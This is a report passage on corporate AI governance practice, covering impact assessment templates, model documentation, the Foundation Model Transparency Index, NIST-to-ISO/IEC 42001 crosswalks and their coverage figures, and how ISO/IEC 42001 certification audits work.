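*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's own review of the first 20 reports, is more positive but describes much the same practices. Red teaming, layered safeguards and plans for handling incidents were common, and companies were using their existing committees and boards to oversee AI. Some organisations that build highly capable models had set capability thresholds. Consumer-facing companies tended to publish documents about their models, while firms that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Several participants found the exercise useful internally because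 it made technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty. That is a fair concern, but without some way to compare reports, a company with strong practices gains little from disclosing them.

The OECD released version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the new version is open to a wider range of organisations that develop, deploy or provide advanced AI. By the end of November, the OECD's register listed 35 reports published since the start of October, including new ones from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's report dates from October 2025. An unnamed American entry is probably Google's, and neither IBM nor Meta appears. The OECD does not check submissions and warns that taking part does not certify compliance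 with the code of conduct.

Organisations that volunteer a report are also likely to have more to show than those that don't. *Unmitigated?*, a study from November 2026, avoids this problem by starting from the world's 100 largest companies, whether or not they had joined any scheme. It found that 71 of them reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but that companies rarely linked a measure to a specific risk. A reader might learn that a bank trains its staff and has an AI committee without learning whether either is meant to prevent biased lending, leaked data or something else. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire has no question about which risks an organisation faces or which measure addresses which risk, so a company can complete it without naming any risk that its own systems pose.

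## Impact assessment templates and model documentation

Teams usually use a form to record how they applied the company's principles and internal rules to a product. An impact assessment is an internal record that the product team completes, ideally before it builds anything, and outsiders rarely see it. Companies publish model documentation, such as model cards, to describe a finished model or product.

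### Microsoft's Impact Assessment Template

The best-known public form is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), which has five parts and starts the company's internal release review. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offered it in March 2026, but the company has rebuilt its Standard, so staff may now use a different version.

In the first part, the team describes the system's purpose and features, the countries and languages it will serve, and how customers will get it. The team also names the assessment's reviewers and lists the system's intended uses, which Microsoft defines by who will use the system, for what task, and where. For example, one intended use of an automatic summary feature is a nurse summarising patient notes at the end of a shift.

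The team completes the second part separately for each intended use. It starts with fitness for purpose, meaning how the system will solve the user's problem. It then lists the stakeholders in a table, with the potential benefits and harms for each. The team identifies who will oversee the system, who will make decisions with its output, and whom those decisions will be about. To assess fairness, it considers whether the system could work less well for some groups, distribute opportunities unfairly, or produce demeaning or stereotyped output. Four multiple-choice questions cover the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task, the role of humans and the complexity of the setting.

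Part three covers what could go wrong, including predictable failures and misuse, and the triggers for a Sensitive Uses review. Part four is about data. In the last part, the team lists all the harms in one table, matches them to goals in Microsoft's Standard, and gives its "initial ideas for mitigations". The team also marks which of the Standard's 17 goals apply.

Reviewers then sign a statement that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise. At a minimum, the PM (the product or programme manager) should verify that the document is complete. These are reasonable checks on how the team worked, but a signature doesn't confirm that the listed harms are the right ones or that the mitigations will work. The form also has no field for how likely or severe a harm is, so a minor annoyance and a wrongful refusal of medical care would each get one row.

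### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company is building a tool that ranks job applicants. Its customers receive about 400 applications for each vacancy, and their recruiters choose people to interview from the top of the list. The team might complete the main fields like this:

| Field | What the team writes | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Recruiters at large employers use the ranking to choose whom to interview | How far down the list recruiters read |
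| Fitness for purpose | The ranking saves recruiters many hours of reading | Whether highly ranked applicants do the job better |
| Stakeholders and harms | Applicants could miss an interview they deserved | How many would, and who they are |
| Fairness in allocating opportunities | Women and older applicants may rank lower because of career breaks | How large the difference is |
| Role of humans | The system does not proceed unless a person approves | How often recruiters depart from the ranking |
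| Impact of failure | A well-qualified applicant may rank too low | How often this happens, since employers never see rejected applicants at work |
| Mitigation | Remove names and test for bias | Whether either step changes the rankings |
| Sign-off | An engineer, a designer and the product manager approve | Whether any applicant would agree with the assessment |

Every answer in the middle column is sensible, but a conscientious team could write them in an afternoon without running the tool on a single application.

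The exercise still has some value. The team must consider applicants, who are not its customers and will never negotiate a contract with it. Because the tool affects access to employment, the answer to the first Sensitive Uses question is yes, which brings in reviewers from outside the team. The fairness goal on opportunities also applies, and the Standard requires testing for it.

The question about the role of humans is the easiest to answer misleadingly. The team picks the option with the most human control because a recruiter approves every invitation, but if recruiters read only the top 20 of 400 applications, the tool in effect rejects the other 380.

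To learn about actual harm, the team would need evidence from outside the form. It could run the tool on old applications from people whose later job performance is known, and compare how often each demographic group reaches the top 20. It could also ask recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranks. After launch, it could track complaints and how often recruiters override the ranking. But the template has no dedicated field for test results or complaints, so a team could complete its yearly update without adding any evidence.

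### A completed assessment from New Zealand

Completed assessments are hard to find, but one was released under New Zealand's official information law. Callaghan Innovation, a government agency, used Microsoft's template in 2024 to assess a pilot chatbot that answered questions about public services. The released copy of *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, has no completion date and may be a draft.

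The staff wrote that the chatbot could give incorrect answers, that users might trick it into producing harmful output, and that it could repeat biases in government websites. Only bias appears in the summary table, although Microsoft's instructions call for listing every harm there. The sign-off row is blank, and the list of supported languages is still a placeholder.

Some of the answers are also difficult to reconcile. Whitman and colleagues noted that people might act on the chatbot's output, but marked the goal on decision-making as not applicable because users should not treat the output as advice. They answered no to all three Sensitive Uses questions, including one on access to social welfare benefits and services, although one of the chatbot's suggested opening questions was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?" They classed the setting as simple, even though the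 plan was to put the chatbot on a public website and Microsoft's example of a simple setting is a controlled research environment.

One possible draft from outside Microsoft is weak evidence of how the company's own teams use the form, and Microsoft's reviewers might have caught these problems. The draft does show that a disclaimer can take the place of an analysis. Telling users to check the answers is sensible, but it doesn't establish how many will or what happens to those who don't.

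The agency withheld the entire table of stakeholders, benefits and harms, citing a provision that protects "free and frank opinions". Staff may well write more honestly when they expect privacy, but the public could not see the most informative page.

### What ISO/IEC 42005 recommends

The international guidance on impact assessments covers much of the same ground as Microsoft's form and adds more about the process around it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42005, has two main clauses. Clause 5 is about running the process: when to assess a system, who is responsible, which uses count as sensitive or restricted, who approves the result, and how to monitor it afterwards. Clause 6 lists what the record should contain:

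- the system's purpose, capabilities, and intended and unintended uses
- the data and its quality
- the algorithms and models, including how the organisation developed them
- the places, languages and conditions in which the system will operate
- the people it directly affects, and other interested parties
- benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- measures to address them

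An annex provides an example template, and others explain how to combine the assessment with ISO/IEC 42001 and with privacy or human rights assessments.

ISO/IEC's final draft (2025) is more specific than Microsoft's form about when an assessment goes out of date. It recommends considering a new one when the intended use, the data, the system's performance, the law or customers' expectations change, and completing it before making the change. If the company in the hiring example wanted to retrain its tool on another industry's applications, it would reassess the tool first. The draft also lets organisations use a short screening assessment to decide which systems need a full one, provided they document what they mean by "high-risk".

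ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and each organisation sets its own thresholds. An impact assessment also does not determine how the organisation responds to the results. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005*, which uses a draft of the standard, matches none of the draft's clauses to Manage, the NIST function for responding to risks.

### A template built from three outside texts

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs tried to design one impact assessment template that would suit the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) collected relevant passages from all three and sorted them by topic with two compliance experts to produce a first version. They then held 30-minute sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, and revised the template after each small batch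 of sessions. They stopped at the fifth version, when further sessions revealed no significant new problems.

The resulting template has sections on the system and its use, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance. It defines a use by its purpose, the technical capability behind it, the sector, the organisation or person in charge of the system, and whoever is subject to it. Practitioners had struggled to imagine realistic risks under the headings in the official texts, such as "groups of individuals" and "society". The template therefore groups risks by whether they arise in the technical system, in people's interactions with it, or in its wider effects. Each risk has a likelihood and a level.

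| Subject | Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42005 | Bogucka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | User, task and place | Intended and unintended uses | Purpose, capability, sector, user and subject |
| Size of a harm | No field | Impact scales that the organisation sets | Likelihood and level of each risk |
| Technical detail | Short description, with links | Separate parts on data, algorithms and models | Components, data and evaluation |
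| Mitigations | Initial ideas, matched to Microsoft's goals | Measures to address harms and benefits | Strategies for each group of risks |
| Responsibility | Reviewers sign the form | The organisation defines an approval process | Names who governs the use and how to report problems |

To test the template, Bogucka and colleagues asked a researcher and a designer who had worked on an AI meeting assistant to respond to 32 short statements about it. Two members of the study team turned the responses into a report, and two compliance experts checked it. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then read this report and a baseline with a more conventional layout, and rated both on 12 statements. They found the new report more complete, broader in scope, and slightly more adaptable to other systems. They rated both reports well on suitability for different roles. They rated the new report's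 completeness highest for the NIST and ISO/IEC texts and lowest for the EU AI Act.

The study is useful evidence about readability, but it did not test whether the template helps teams find harms. The baseline contained the same information except for the list of benefits, so the higher completeness ratings must have come mostly from that list and the layout. The raters also read a finished report rather than completing one themselves. Bogucka and colleagues describe the eight practitioners as new to the project, but the practitioners' ages, degrees and specialisms almost exactly match those of eight people who had helped design the template. If the groups overlapped, some raters were judging their own work.

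The researchers also acknowledge that staff may understate harms because they are afraid to report them. A better layout won't fix that. Six participants wanted software to fill in the report automatically, which language models can now do easily. The models may suggest harms a team would have missed, but using them also makes a completed form weaker evidence that anyone thought about the product.

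### How Microsoft's form influenced the outside texts

Companies also help write the documents they later say they follow. In comments on the second draft of the NIST AI RMF, Microsoft (2022) shared its impact assessment template and asked NIST to add a subcategory on completing such assessments. The final framework has teams document risks and potential impacts, but none of its subcategories specifically calls for an impact assessment.

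Two of Microsoft's other requests were more successful. It proposed an inventory of AI systems, and the final text includes one. It also suggested rewording Govern 2.3 so that executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment", and NIST's final version uses exactly those words. Other organisations also commented on the draft, so Microsoft may not have been alone in asking for these changes.

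In the same letter, Microsoft told NIST about ISO/IEC 42005, then at an early stage. The published standard, which came out three years after Microsoft's template, uses the company's terms "sensitive uses" and "restricted uses". Its headings on "geographical area and languages" and "deployment environment complexity" are almost the same as two in the template. The evidence is circumstantial, but the resemblance is close enough to suggest that the drafters consulted the template.

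Where Microsoft's process matches ISO/IEC 42005, the match is partly a result of Microsoft's own earlier choices, so it is weaker evidence of quality than agreement with an independent text would be. This influence isn't improper, because standards would be less practical if nobody with experience of building AI systems helped write them. NIST's work has also influenced Microsoft, which designed a newer form, the *RAI Assessment Template*, to check projects against both the company's Standard and the NIST AI RMF. Microsoft warns in the template that an assessment cannot certify that a system is completely safe or fair.

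### Model cards and other published documents

Outsiders usually have to rely on the documents a company chooses to publish. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short reports on a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. System cards, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish with major models, mainly cover safety tests and safeguards. Several companies have their own versions of these documents.

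| Document | What an outsider can learn | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, test results and known limitations | Details of the training data; how people use the model |
| System card | Risks the developer tested for, and its safeguards | Enough detail to repeat the tests; harm after release |
| Microsoft's transparency notes | How a service works and what customers should consider before using it | The internal impact assessment and the reviewers' objections |
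| Amazon's AI service cards | Intended uses, limitations and design choices for a service | Results in customers' own settings |
| IBM's factsheets | Facts about a model from its development, testing and use | Potentially everything, since an organisation can keep its factsheets internal |

These documents are mainly for customers and developers. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* page, for instance, says that transparency notes help customers make informed decisions about using a technology. An employer could use such a note to decide whether to buy the applicant-ranking tool, but a rejected applicant would learn little from it about their own case.

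The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic measure of what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they built their main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, and the companies could then respond.

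The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall probably reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 26 and 46. Microsoft, which has the most detailed public assessment form, declined to take part and received no score.

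Wan and colleagues argue that such a wide range shows that openness is largely a company's own choice. That is mostly convincing, although IBM also had less reason to guard its methods than companies with far more expensive models. IBM put the cost of a model in the family it was scored on at about $10 million. The index can also prompt disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, and some did so for the first time in response to the index. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protect their models.

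The scores measure disclosure and do not show whether a model is safe. They also describe models from the first half of 2025, which their developers have since replaced. But the pattern in what companies left out is informative:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Tests of risks before release, with results published at release | 4 |
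| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| A risk test that outsiders could repeat | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Companies were much more willing to list risks than to report the results of testing for them. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue. The zero in the last row also weakens the capability results, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data.

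Companies disclosed even less about what happens after release. They earned an average of 25% of the available points on usage data and 29% on impact, and none gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Without those figures, an outsider who knows that a model gives harmful medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000 cannot tell whether that affects a dozen people a day or many thousands.

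## How company frameworks map onto NIST and ISO/IEC documents

A company that says its framework follows NIST or ISO/IEC documents is claiming that items in its own documents correspond to items in those. Microsoft makes this claim partly by using NIST's terms. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) lists the components of Microsoft's responsible-AI programme as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, the four NIST functions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) uses the same four words as headings, and Microsoft describes the case studies for its 2026 report as "grounded in" the NIST framework.

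A company framework can use NIST's headings but put different content under them. NIST puts the decision whether to proceed with a system under Manage. Microsoft's 2025 report covers risk reduction under Manage but discusses release decisions in a separate chapter, and its 2026 web page presents central review before release as a complement to NIST's four functions. This arrangement may well be clearer for Microsoft's staff, but it means the two versions of "Manage" are not directly comparable.

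Many other organisations cite the same texts. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 survey, run with the consultancy McKinsey, of what influences business leaders' decisions on responsible AI. In it, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named the NIST AI RMF. The EU's general data protection law came first with 60%, followed by the EU AI Act with 43%, while 12% reported no such influence. The survey left out China, and it can't show a trend for the two voluntary texts because both were new options that year. An organisation could also name a text it had read but not adopted, so the figures are better evidence of attention than of adoption.

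### How a crosswalk is made

A crosswalk lists specific matches between documents rather than claiming general alignment. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes the method NIST uses for its cybersecurity and privacy publications. The method suits AI texts equally well. The people making the crosswalk first write down who will use it and for what, then choose how to describe the relationships, and finally compare the items pair by pair.

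The second step matters most to a reader. In the simplest style, which Scarfone and colleagues call a concept crosswalk, the table records only that two items are related. In a more demanding style based on set theory, the mapper decides whether one item equals, contains, is part of or only overlaps with the other, and states whether the comparison concerns their wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. The simple style is quicker, but its users still have to read both documents to learn what a match means.

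The crosswalk from the NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 is of the simple kind. NIST hosts it as a table that places each subcategory beside the related clauses and controls, with no explanation of any match. Three of its rows look like this:

| NIST subcategory, shortened | Related items in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.3: processes to decide how much risk management is needed, given the organisation's risk tolerance | Clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, on planning for, assessing and treating AI risks |
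| Map 5.1: the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact | 6.1.2 AI risk assessment; B.5.2 AI system impact assessment process |
| Measure 2.11: fairness and bias evaluated, and results documented | B.5.4 Assessing impact on individuals and groups; B.5.5 Assessing societal impacts |

The Govern 1.3 row is a reasonable match, since an organisation that works through the three clauses will have the processes NIST describes. Items that begin with B come from Annex B, which gives advice on applying each control. Each control has the same number in Annex A, so B.5.4 is advice on control A.5.4. Strictly speaking, the table therefore matches NIST's outcomes to recommendations, although the corresponding requirements are easy to look up.

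NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the provider of the table comparing the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft worked from the standard's final draft before publication. NIST staff check that each submission reflects the AI RMF accurately and does not advertise a product. Listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the document compared with the AI RMF, or that either document fully covers the other.

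NIST also requires the other text to be free online, which seems to conflict with ISO and IEC charging for theirs. Readers who rely on free material can see the titles of the matched clauses but not their requirements, so they cannot check the matches. Microsoft also cites both texts and holds a certificate under one of them. This is a good reason to want a second opinion, though it is not evidence of bias.

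Parts of the table need checking. It matches control B.8.4, "Communication of incidents", with Measure 2.1, which is about documenting test sets and metrics, but not with Manage 4.3, which is about communicating incidents to the people affected. Two items also have the wrong titles. The Map 1.4 row lists B.2.2, the control on AI policy, as "Customers", and the Govern 3.2 row gives the title "Management review inputs" to a control on roles and responsibilities. These are small errors in a long table, but a company that copied the matches into its compliance software would copy the errors too.

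### What a coverage figure measures

People often summarise a crosswalk as a percentage. For the NIST framework, coverage is the number of subcategories with at least one match, divided by 72. Microsoft's table has 73 rows because Govern 5.2 appears twice, and every row has an entry. All 19 subcategories of Govern are matched, as are the 18 of Map, 22 of Measure and 13 of Manage:

coverage of NIST by ISO/IEC 42001 = 72 ÷ 72 = 100%

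The figure does not show that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has done everything in the NIST framework, or that a company following the NIST framework is ready for certification.

In the reverse direction, all 38 ISO/IEC controls appear in the table, but only 21 of the 24 second-level clauses do. The table omits clauses 4.2 (needs and expectations of interested parties), 6.3 (planning changes to the management system) and 8.1 (operational planning and control). An organisation that used the table as its certification checklist would overlook all three.

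Even the 38 out of 38 figure depends partly on a match whose basis is hard to see. Control 3.3, on a channel for reporting concerns, appears only once, beside Manage 2.2, which is about sustaining the value of deployed systems. If Microsoft had left out this match, Manage 2.2 would still have seven others and coverage of the NIST text would still be 100%, but the comparison would no longer include a control that protects staff who raise concerns.

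In *UGAF-ITS*, a crosswalk of the NIST, ISO/IEC and EU texts for intelligent transport systems, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) treat one requirement as stricter than another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not the other way round. By this test, clause 6.1.3 is stricter than Govern 1.3. An organisation can have sound processes for deciding how much risk management it needs without writing a Statement of Applicability, which clause 6.1.3 requires.

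Sometimes two matched items overlap but neither is stricter, and a company that has done one still has work to do on the other. For example, clause 9.2.2, on the internal audit programme, is one of the matches for Measure 1.3, on involving people who did not build the system in regular assessments. A colleague from another team could review a model every year without the organisation having any audit programme. An organisation could also run an excellent audit programme without consulting the communities its models affect, which Measure 1.3 calls for where the organisation's risk tolerance makes it necessary.

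The choice of denominator can also change the result. Butt and colleagues report coverage of 88.7% for the NIST framework in their fullest scenarios. That figure represents 55 of 62 subcategories, because they excluded ten others as too preliminary to turn into controls. Against all 72, the same 55 matches would give 76%. They disclose the exclusion and warn that coverage does not measure compliance, but percentages are often quoted without such caveats.

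Butt and colleagues' work also shows how little a consistency check can establish. Their software followed every link from 154 source requirements to 12 combined controls and on to the supporting documents, and found none broken. But six of the 12 controls cite Annex A items numbered from A.12 to A.18, and Annex A ends at A.10. The software checked the links only against the team's own catalogue, so it could not detect where the catalogue differed from the standard. The team acknowledges that outside experts have not yet assessed the mappings, and it has not yet measured whether two people applying the method would reach the same matches.

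### Where the common company elements fit

The elements that recur in company frameworks have counterparts in both the NIST and ISO/IEC documents. The table below, based mainly on Microsoft's crosswalk, shows only the closest matches and lists controls by their Annex A numbers. An asterisk marks a control that is missing from the relevant row of the crosswalk but clearly belongs there.

| Company element | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company still decides |
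|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Govern 1.2 | Clause 5.2; A.2.2 | Which principle gives way in a conflict |
| Internal rules for staff | Govern 1.2, 1.4 | Clauses 6.1.2, 6.1.3, 8.3; A.6.1.3 | How demanding the rules are |
| Named people in charge | Govern 2.1, 2.3 | Clauses 5.1, 5.3; A.3.2 | Who can overrule them |
| Impact assessment | Map 1.1, 5.1 | Clauses 6.1.2, 6.1.4; A.5.2 to A.5.5 | How much harm is too much |
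| Extra review for sensitive uses | Govern 1.3, loosely | Clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, loosely | Which uses are sensitive, and who reviews them |
| Testing before release | Measure 2.5, 2.6, 2.11 | Clause 8.2; A.5.4, A.6.2.4 | The pass mark |
| Decision to release | Manage 1.1 | A.6.1.3, A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5*, A.9.2 to A.9.4 | Who can refuse a launch |
| Monitoring after release | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 | Clause 9.1; A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8 | When to withdraw a product |
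| Incident response | Manage 4.3 | Clause 9.3.2; A.6.2.6, A.8.4*, A.8.5 | How serious an incident must be before the public hears of it |
| Documents for users | Map 2.2, Measure 2.9 | A.6.2.7, A.8.2 | How much outsiders can read |

Almost every element has a place in both texts, so any large developer with a reasonably complete programme could correctly claim alignment. The matches are weakest for sensitive uses and the power to refuse a launch, because neither text lists the uses that need special review or gives a particular person or body a veto. The seven developers also differ most on these elements, so a mapping is least informative about the parts of a framework that would help a customer tell them apart.

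### One harm in three texts

The applicant-ranking tool from the previous section is a test case for one entry. In the company's impact assessment, the team wrote that applicants could miss an interview they deserved, and that women and older applicants might rank lower because of career breaks.

This entry corresponds to NIST's Map 1.1, under which the team documents potential positive and negative impacts on individuals and communities. Microsoft's crosswalk links Map 1.1 to clause 6.1.4 on impact assessment and to controls A.5.2 to A.5.5, which cover the assessment process, its documentation, and effects on individuals, groups and society. The mapping works well so far, because the completed form is useful evidence for both outside documents and the team would gain nothing by recording the harm separately for each.

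The next step is Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST suggests basing these estimates on sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Microsoft's public form has no field for either, so the entry falls short of Map 5.1. The crosswalk links Map 5.1 to clause 6.1.2 on risk assessment, which calls for an estimate of likelihood. A team that noticed the gap would have to record the missing estimates outside the form.

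Measure 2.11 then calls for an evaluation of fairness with documented results, which means running the tool on real or realistic applications. The crosswalk matches Measure 2.11 only to controls A.5.4 and A.5.5, which are both about assessing impacts and are already addressed by the completed form. That row omits A.6.2.4, the control on verification and validation, so a manager working from the table alone could mark the fairness evaluation as covered even though nobody has tested the tool.

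Suppose the team runs the test on 400 old applications, half from men and half from women. The top 20 applicants on the list are 14 men and six women, or 7% of the men and 3% of the women. The team can record this result as both an evaluation for Measure 2.11 and evidence for its ISO/IEC impact assessment.

The three documents do not settle whether to sell the tool. Under NIST's Manage 1.1, someone has to decide whether to proceed, but neither NIST nor ISO/IEC sets a maximum gap between groups. Microsoft's 2022 Standard lets the team set the maximum, and exceeding it does not automatically stop a launch. A company could therefore follow all three documents, keep excellent records, and still release a tool that puts men at the top of the list more than twice as often as women, though the law might prevent this.

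### Where mapping fails

The ranking tool shows one difficulty, which is that some duties apply to an organisation and others to a system. Control A.5.2 calls for an impact assessment process, and a software company with 50 AI products needs only one. Map 1.1 calls for an account of each product's purpose and potential impacts, so the same company needs 50. Dhiman points out that a NIST activity has to appear twice in a combined programme, once as a rule for the organisation and once as a record for each system. If a table listed only the process, a company with a good process would look complete even if 20 of its records were missing.

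The problem grows when several organisations share a system. The software company can test its ranking model, but the employer determines how far down the list recruiters read and how often they depart from it. In its guidance, Microsoft tells business customers to set policies that reflect their own risk tolerance and to ensure that people review AI output. The software company's mapping is not evidence that the employer has done either. Butt and colleagues address a similar problem in road transport, where carmakers, roadside operators and cloud companies each hold part of the evidence. They assign each control to the place where someone can both carry it out and observe the result. For the ranking tool, that would make the employer responsible for most of the evidence on human oversight, even though the software company wrote the impact assessment.

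Matches between the texts are also many-to-many. Microsoft's crosswalk links Govern 4.3, on testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, to nine ISO/IEC items. The ISO/IEC advice on assessing impacts on individuals and groups appears beside 16 NIST subcategories, more than a fifth of the total. A single impact assessment can therefore support a large part of a company's claim to follow NIST, even if it is careless, because the table does not distinguish between an item that is central to a subcategory and one that contributes a paragraph.

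The texts also reflect different ideas of what is being assessed, which in Dhiman's bank example led to three verdicts on one credit-scoring model. Even documents of a similar kind do not always match. INCITS, a US standards body, compared the NIST framework with ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications. In the resulting table, which NIST hosts, two of NIST's seven trustworthy characteristics, "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", have no counterpart in the guide's discussion of trustworthiness. Controllability, predictability and dependability, which the guide does discuss there, have no counterpart on the NIST side. Either text may still cover the missing subjects elsewhere, but the blanks show readers where the comparison stops, which makes the table easier to trust than one with every row filled.

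The texts agree almost perfectly on risk tolerance, but that agreement can hide differences between companies. The crosswalk matches Map 1.5, on setting and documenting risk tolerance, to clause 6.1.1, and both let the organisation choose the level. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), an adaptation of the NIST framework for Canada by the founder of a company in the field, calls the NIST approach to risk "organization-determined". Two employers could use the same crosswalk and produce identical documents, but one might accept the gap between 7% and 3% and the other might refuse to buy the tool. Improving the crosswalk would not reveal this difference, which appears only in the tolerances themselves, and companies seldom have to publish those.

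Finally, the texts change after someone has matched them. NIST's list includes a January 2023 crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, that relied on a final draft. NIST now marks that crosswalk as superseded, and INCITS supplied a revised version in August 2025. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 also relies on a final draft, but the list gives no date for it and shows no replacement, almost three years after the standard was published.

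Other documents are changing faster. Etemad's catalogue of controls grew from 31 in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026, partly in response to new threats from AI agents. Microsoft has replaced its 2022 Standard, so a table that matched that document's 17 goals would now be out of date, and outsiders cannot redo it without the new text. NIST's own revision will require another round of mapping. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) commits the agency to keep aligning its guidance with international standards, which should help, but claims of alignment without version numbers will become harder to interpret each year.

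### What shared controls can save

Mapping is still useful because organisations that handle each text separately tend to build parallel lists of AI systems, risk registers and oversight procedures, often in different departments. Security staff may pursue the ISO/IEC certificate while engineers adopt the NIST functions and lawyers read the EU AI Act. Dhiman argues that the three texts overlap enough to justify a single set of controls and body of evidence. All three call for continuous governance throughout a system's life, as well as risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers.

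Dhiman's proposed Unified AI Governance Taxonomy has five layers and eight domains. The layers describe how the texts differ: their purpose, whom or what they govern, their concept of risk, their controls, and what counts as evidence. The domains, such as data governance and human oversight, cover the practical content the texts share. Each control links to the clause, subcategory or article it came from and to the documents that prove it was carried out.

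To apply the taxonomy, a company would list and classify its AI systems, assemble reusable controls for each level of risk, decide which documents will serve as evidence, and then keep all of this up to date. For the ranking tool, one well-designed bias test could support the NIST evaluation, the ISO/IEC impact assessment and the company's own fairness goal, so the team would run it only once. If the EU deadline or a NIST subcategory number changed, the company would correct a link without changing the test.

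Separating the layers is the most valuable part of the design because it deals with several of the failures described above. A company that records legal status, measured risk and organisational controls in separate fields is less likely to mistake one for another. It can also use the links to sources to find which controls a revision affects. The taxonomy does not solve the problem of risk tolerance, and Dhiman does not claim that it gives a voluntary certificate legal force.

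It is uncertain how much work the approach would save. The taxonomy's two worked examples, the credit-scoring model and a system that helps radiologists prioritise scans, illustrate the approach but do not test it, and Dhiman leaves measuring the reduction in duplicated controls to future research. Seven of the analysis's sources are practitioner guides, including some from firms that sell compliance software or training and have an interest in making the problem look both serious and solvable.

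Butt and colleagues offer the closest thing to an estimate. They listed 37 documents that a transport project would produce if it handled the NIST, ISO/IEC and EU texts separately, and combined them into 20, a reduction of about 46%. Across four scenarios, the reduction ranged from 25%, for a rural junction with two AI components (16 documents to 12), to 50%. The team wrote all four scenarios itself, without data from any operator, and the result depends on what counts as a separate document. With a starting list of 33, the main reduction falls to 39%, and with 41 it rises to 51%. The work may not fall in proportion to the number of documents, since a combined technical file has to satisfy its most demanding reader. Even so, some saving is very plausible, because a project doesn't need three risk registers for the same model.

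Pairwise tables may not be the best way to map frameworks onto one another. Comparing every pair among 47 frameworks would take 1,081 crosswalks, each of which would need revision whenever either text changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* instead collects more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks and classifies each by its aim, who carries it out, when, and which risk it addresses, among other things. When a framework changes, only its own entries need attention. The classification also shows which risk a measure is supposed to reduce, which a crosswalk does not show and large companies rarely state in their own reports.

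A company that wants outsiders to take its alignment seriously does not need to wait for a better taxonomy. It could publish its own table mapping its framework to the NIST and ISO/IEC documents. The table would give the version of each text, mark each match as full or partial, leave blanks where the company has nothing to enter, and name the document that supports each row. Most of the supporting documents could stay confidential, but customers and auditors would know which ones to ask for or examine.

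## What outside auditors and evaluators check

Crosswalks, impact assessments and progress reports are mostly a company's own account of its work, but some outsiders see more than the public does. Auditors examine how a company manages AI and can certify it against ISO/IEC 42001. Evaluators test models and judge the company's decisions about them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies' offices.

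### How certification works

ISO and IEC do not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies do, and each company chooses and pays its own certifier.

The company first sets the scope of its management system. The software company with the applicant-ranking tool, for example, could include everything it sells or only that tool. The company then assesses its risks, chooses its controls and writes its Statement of Applicability, which gives the auditor a list to check. Some companies also pay for a readiness assessment, a practice audit that identifies gaps but doesn't lead to a certificate.

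The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope, the AI policy, the risk assessments and the Statement of Applicability, to judge whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow those documents. At the software company, the auditor might pick the ranking tool, check that the reviewers approved its impact assessment, and ask for the results of the fairness test the team had planned.

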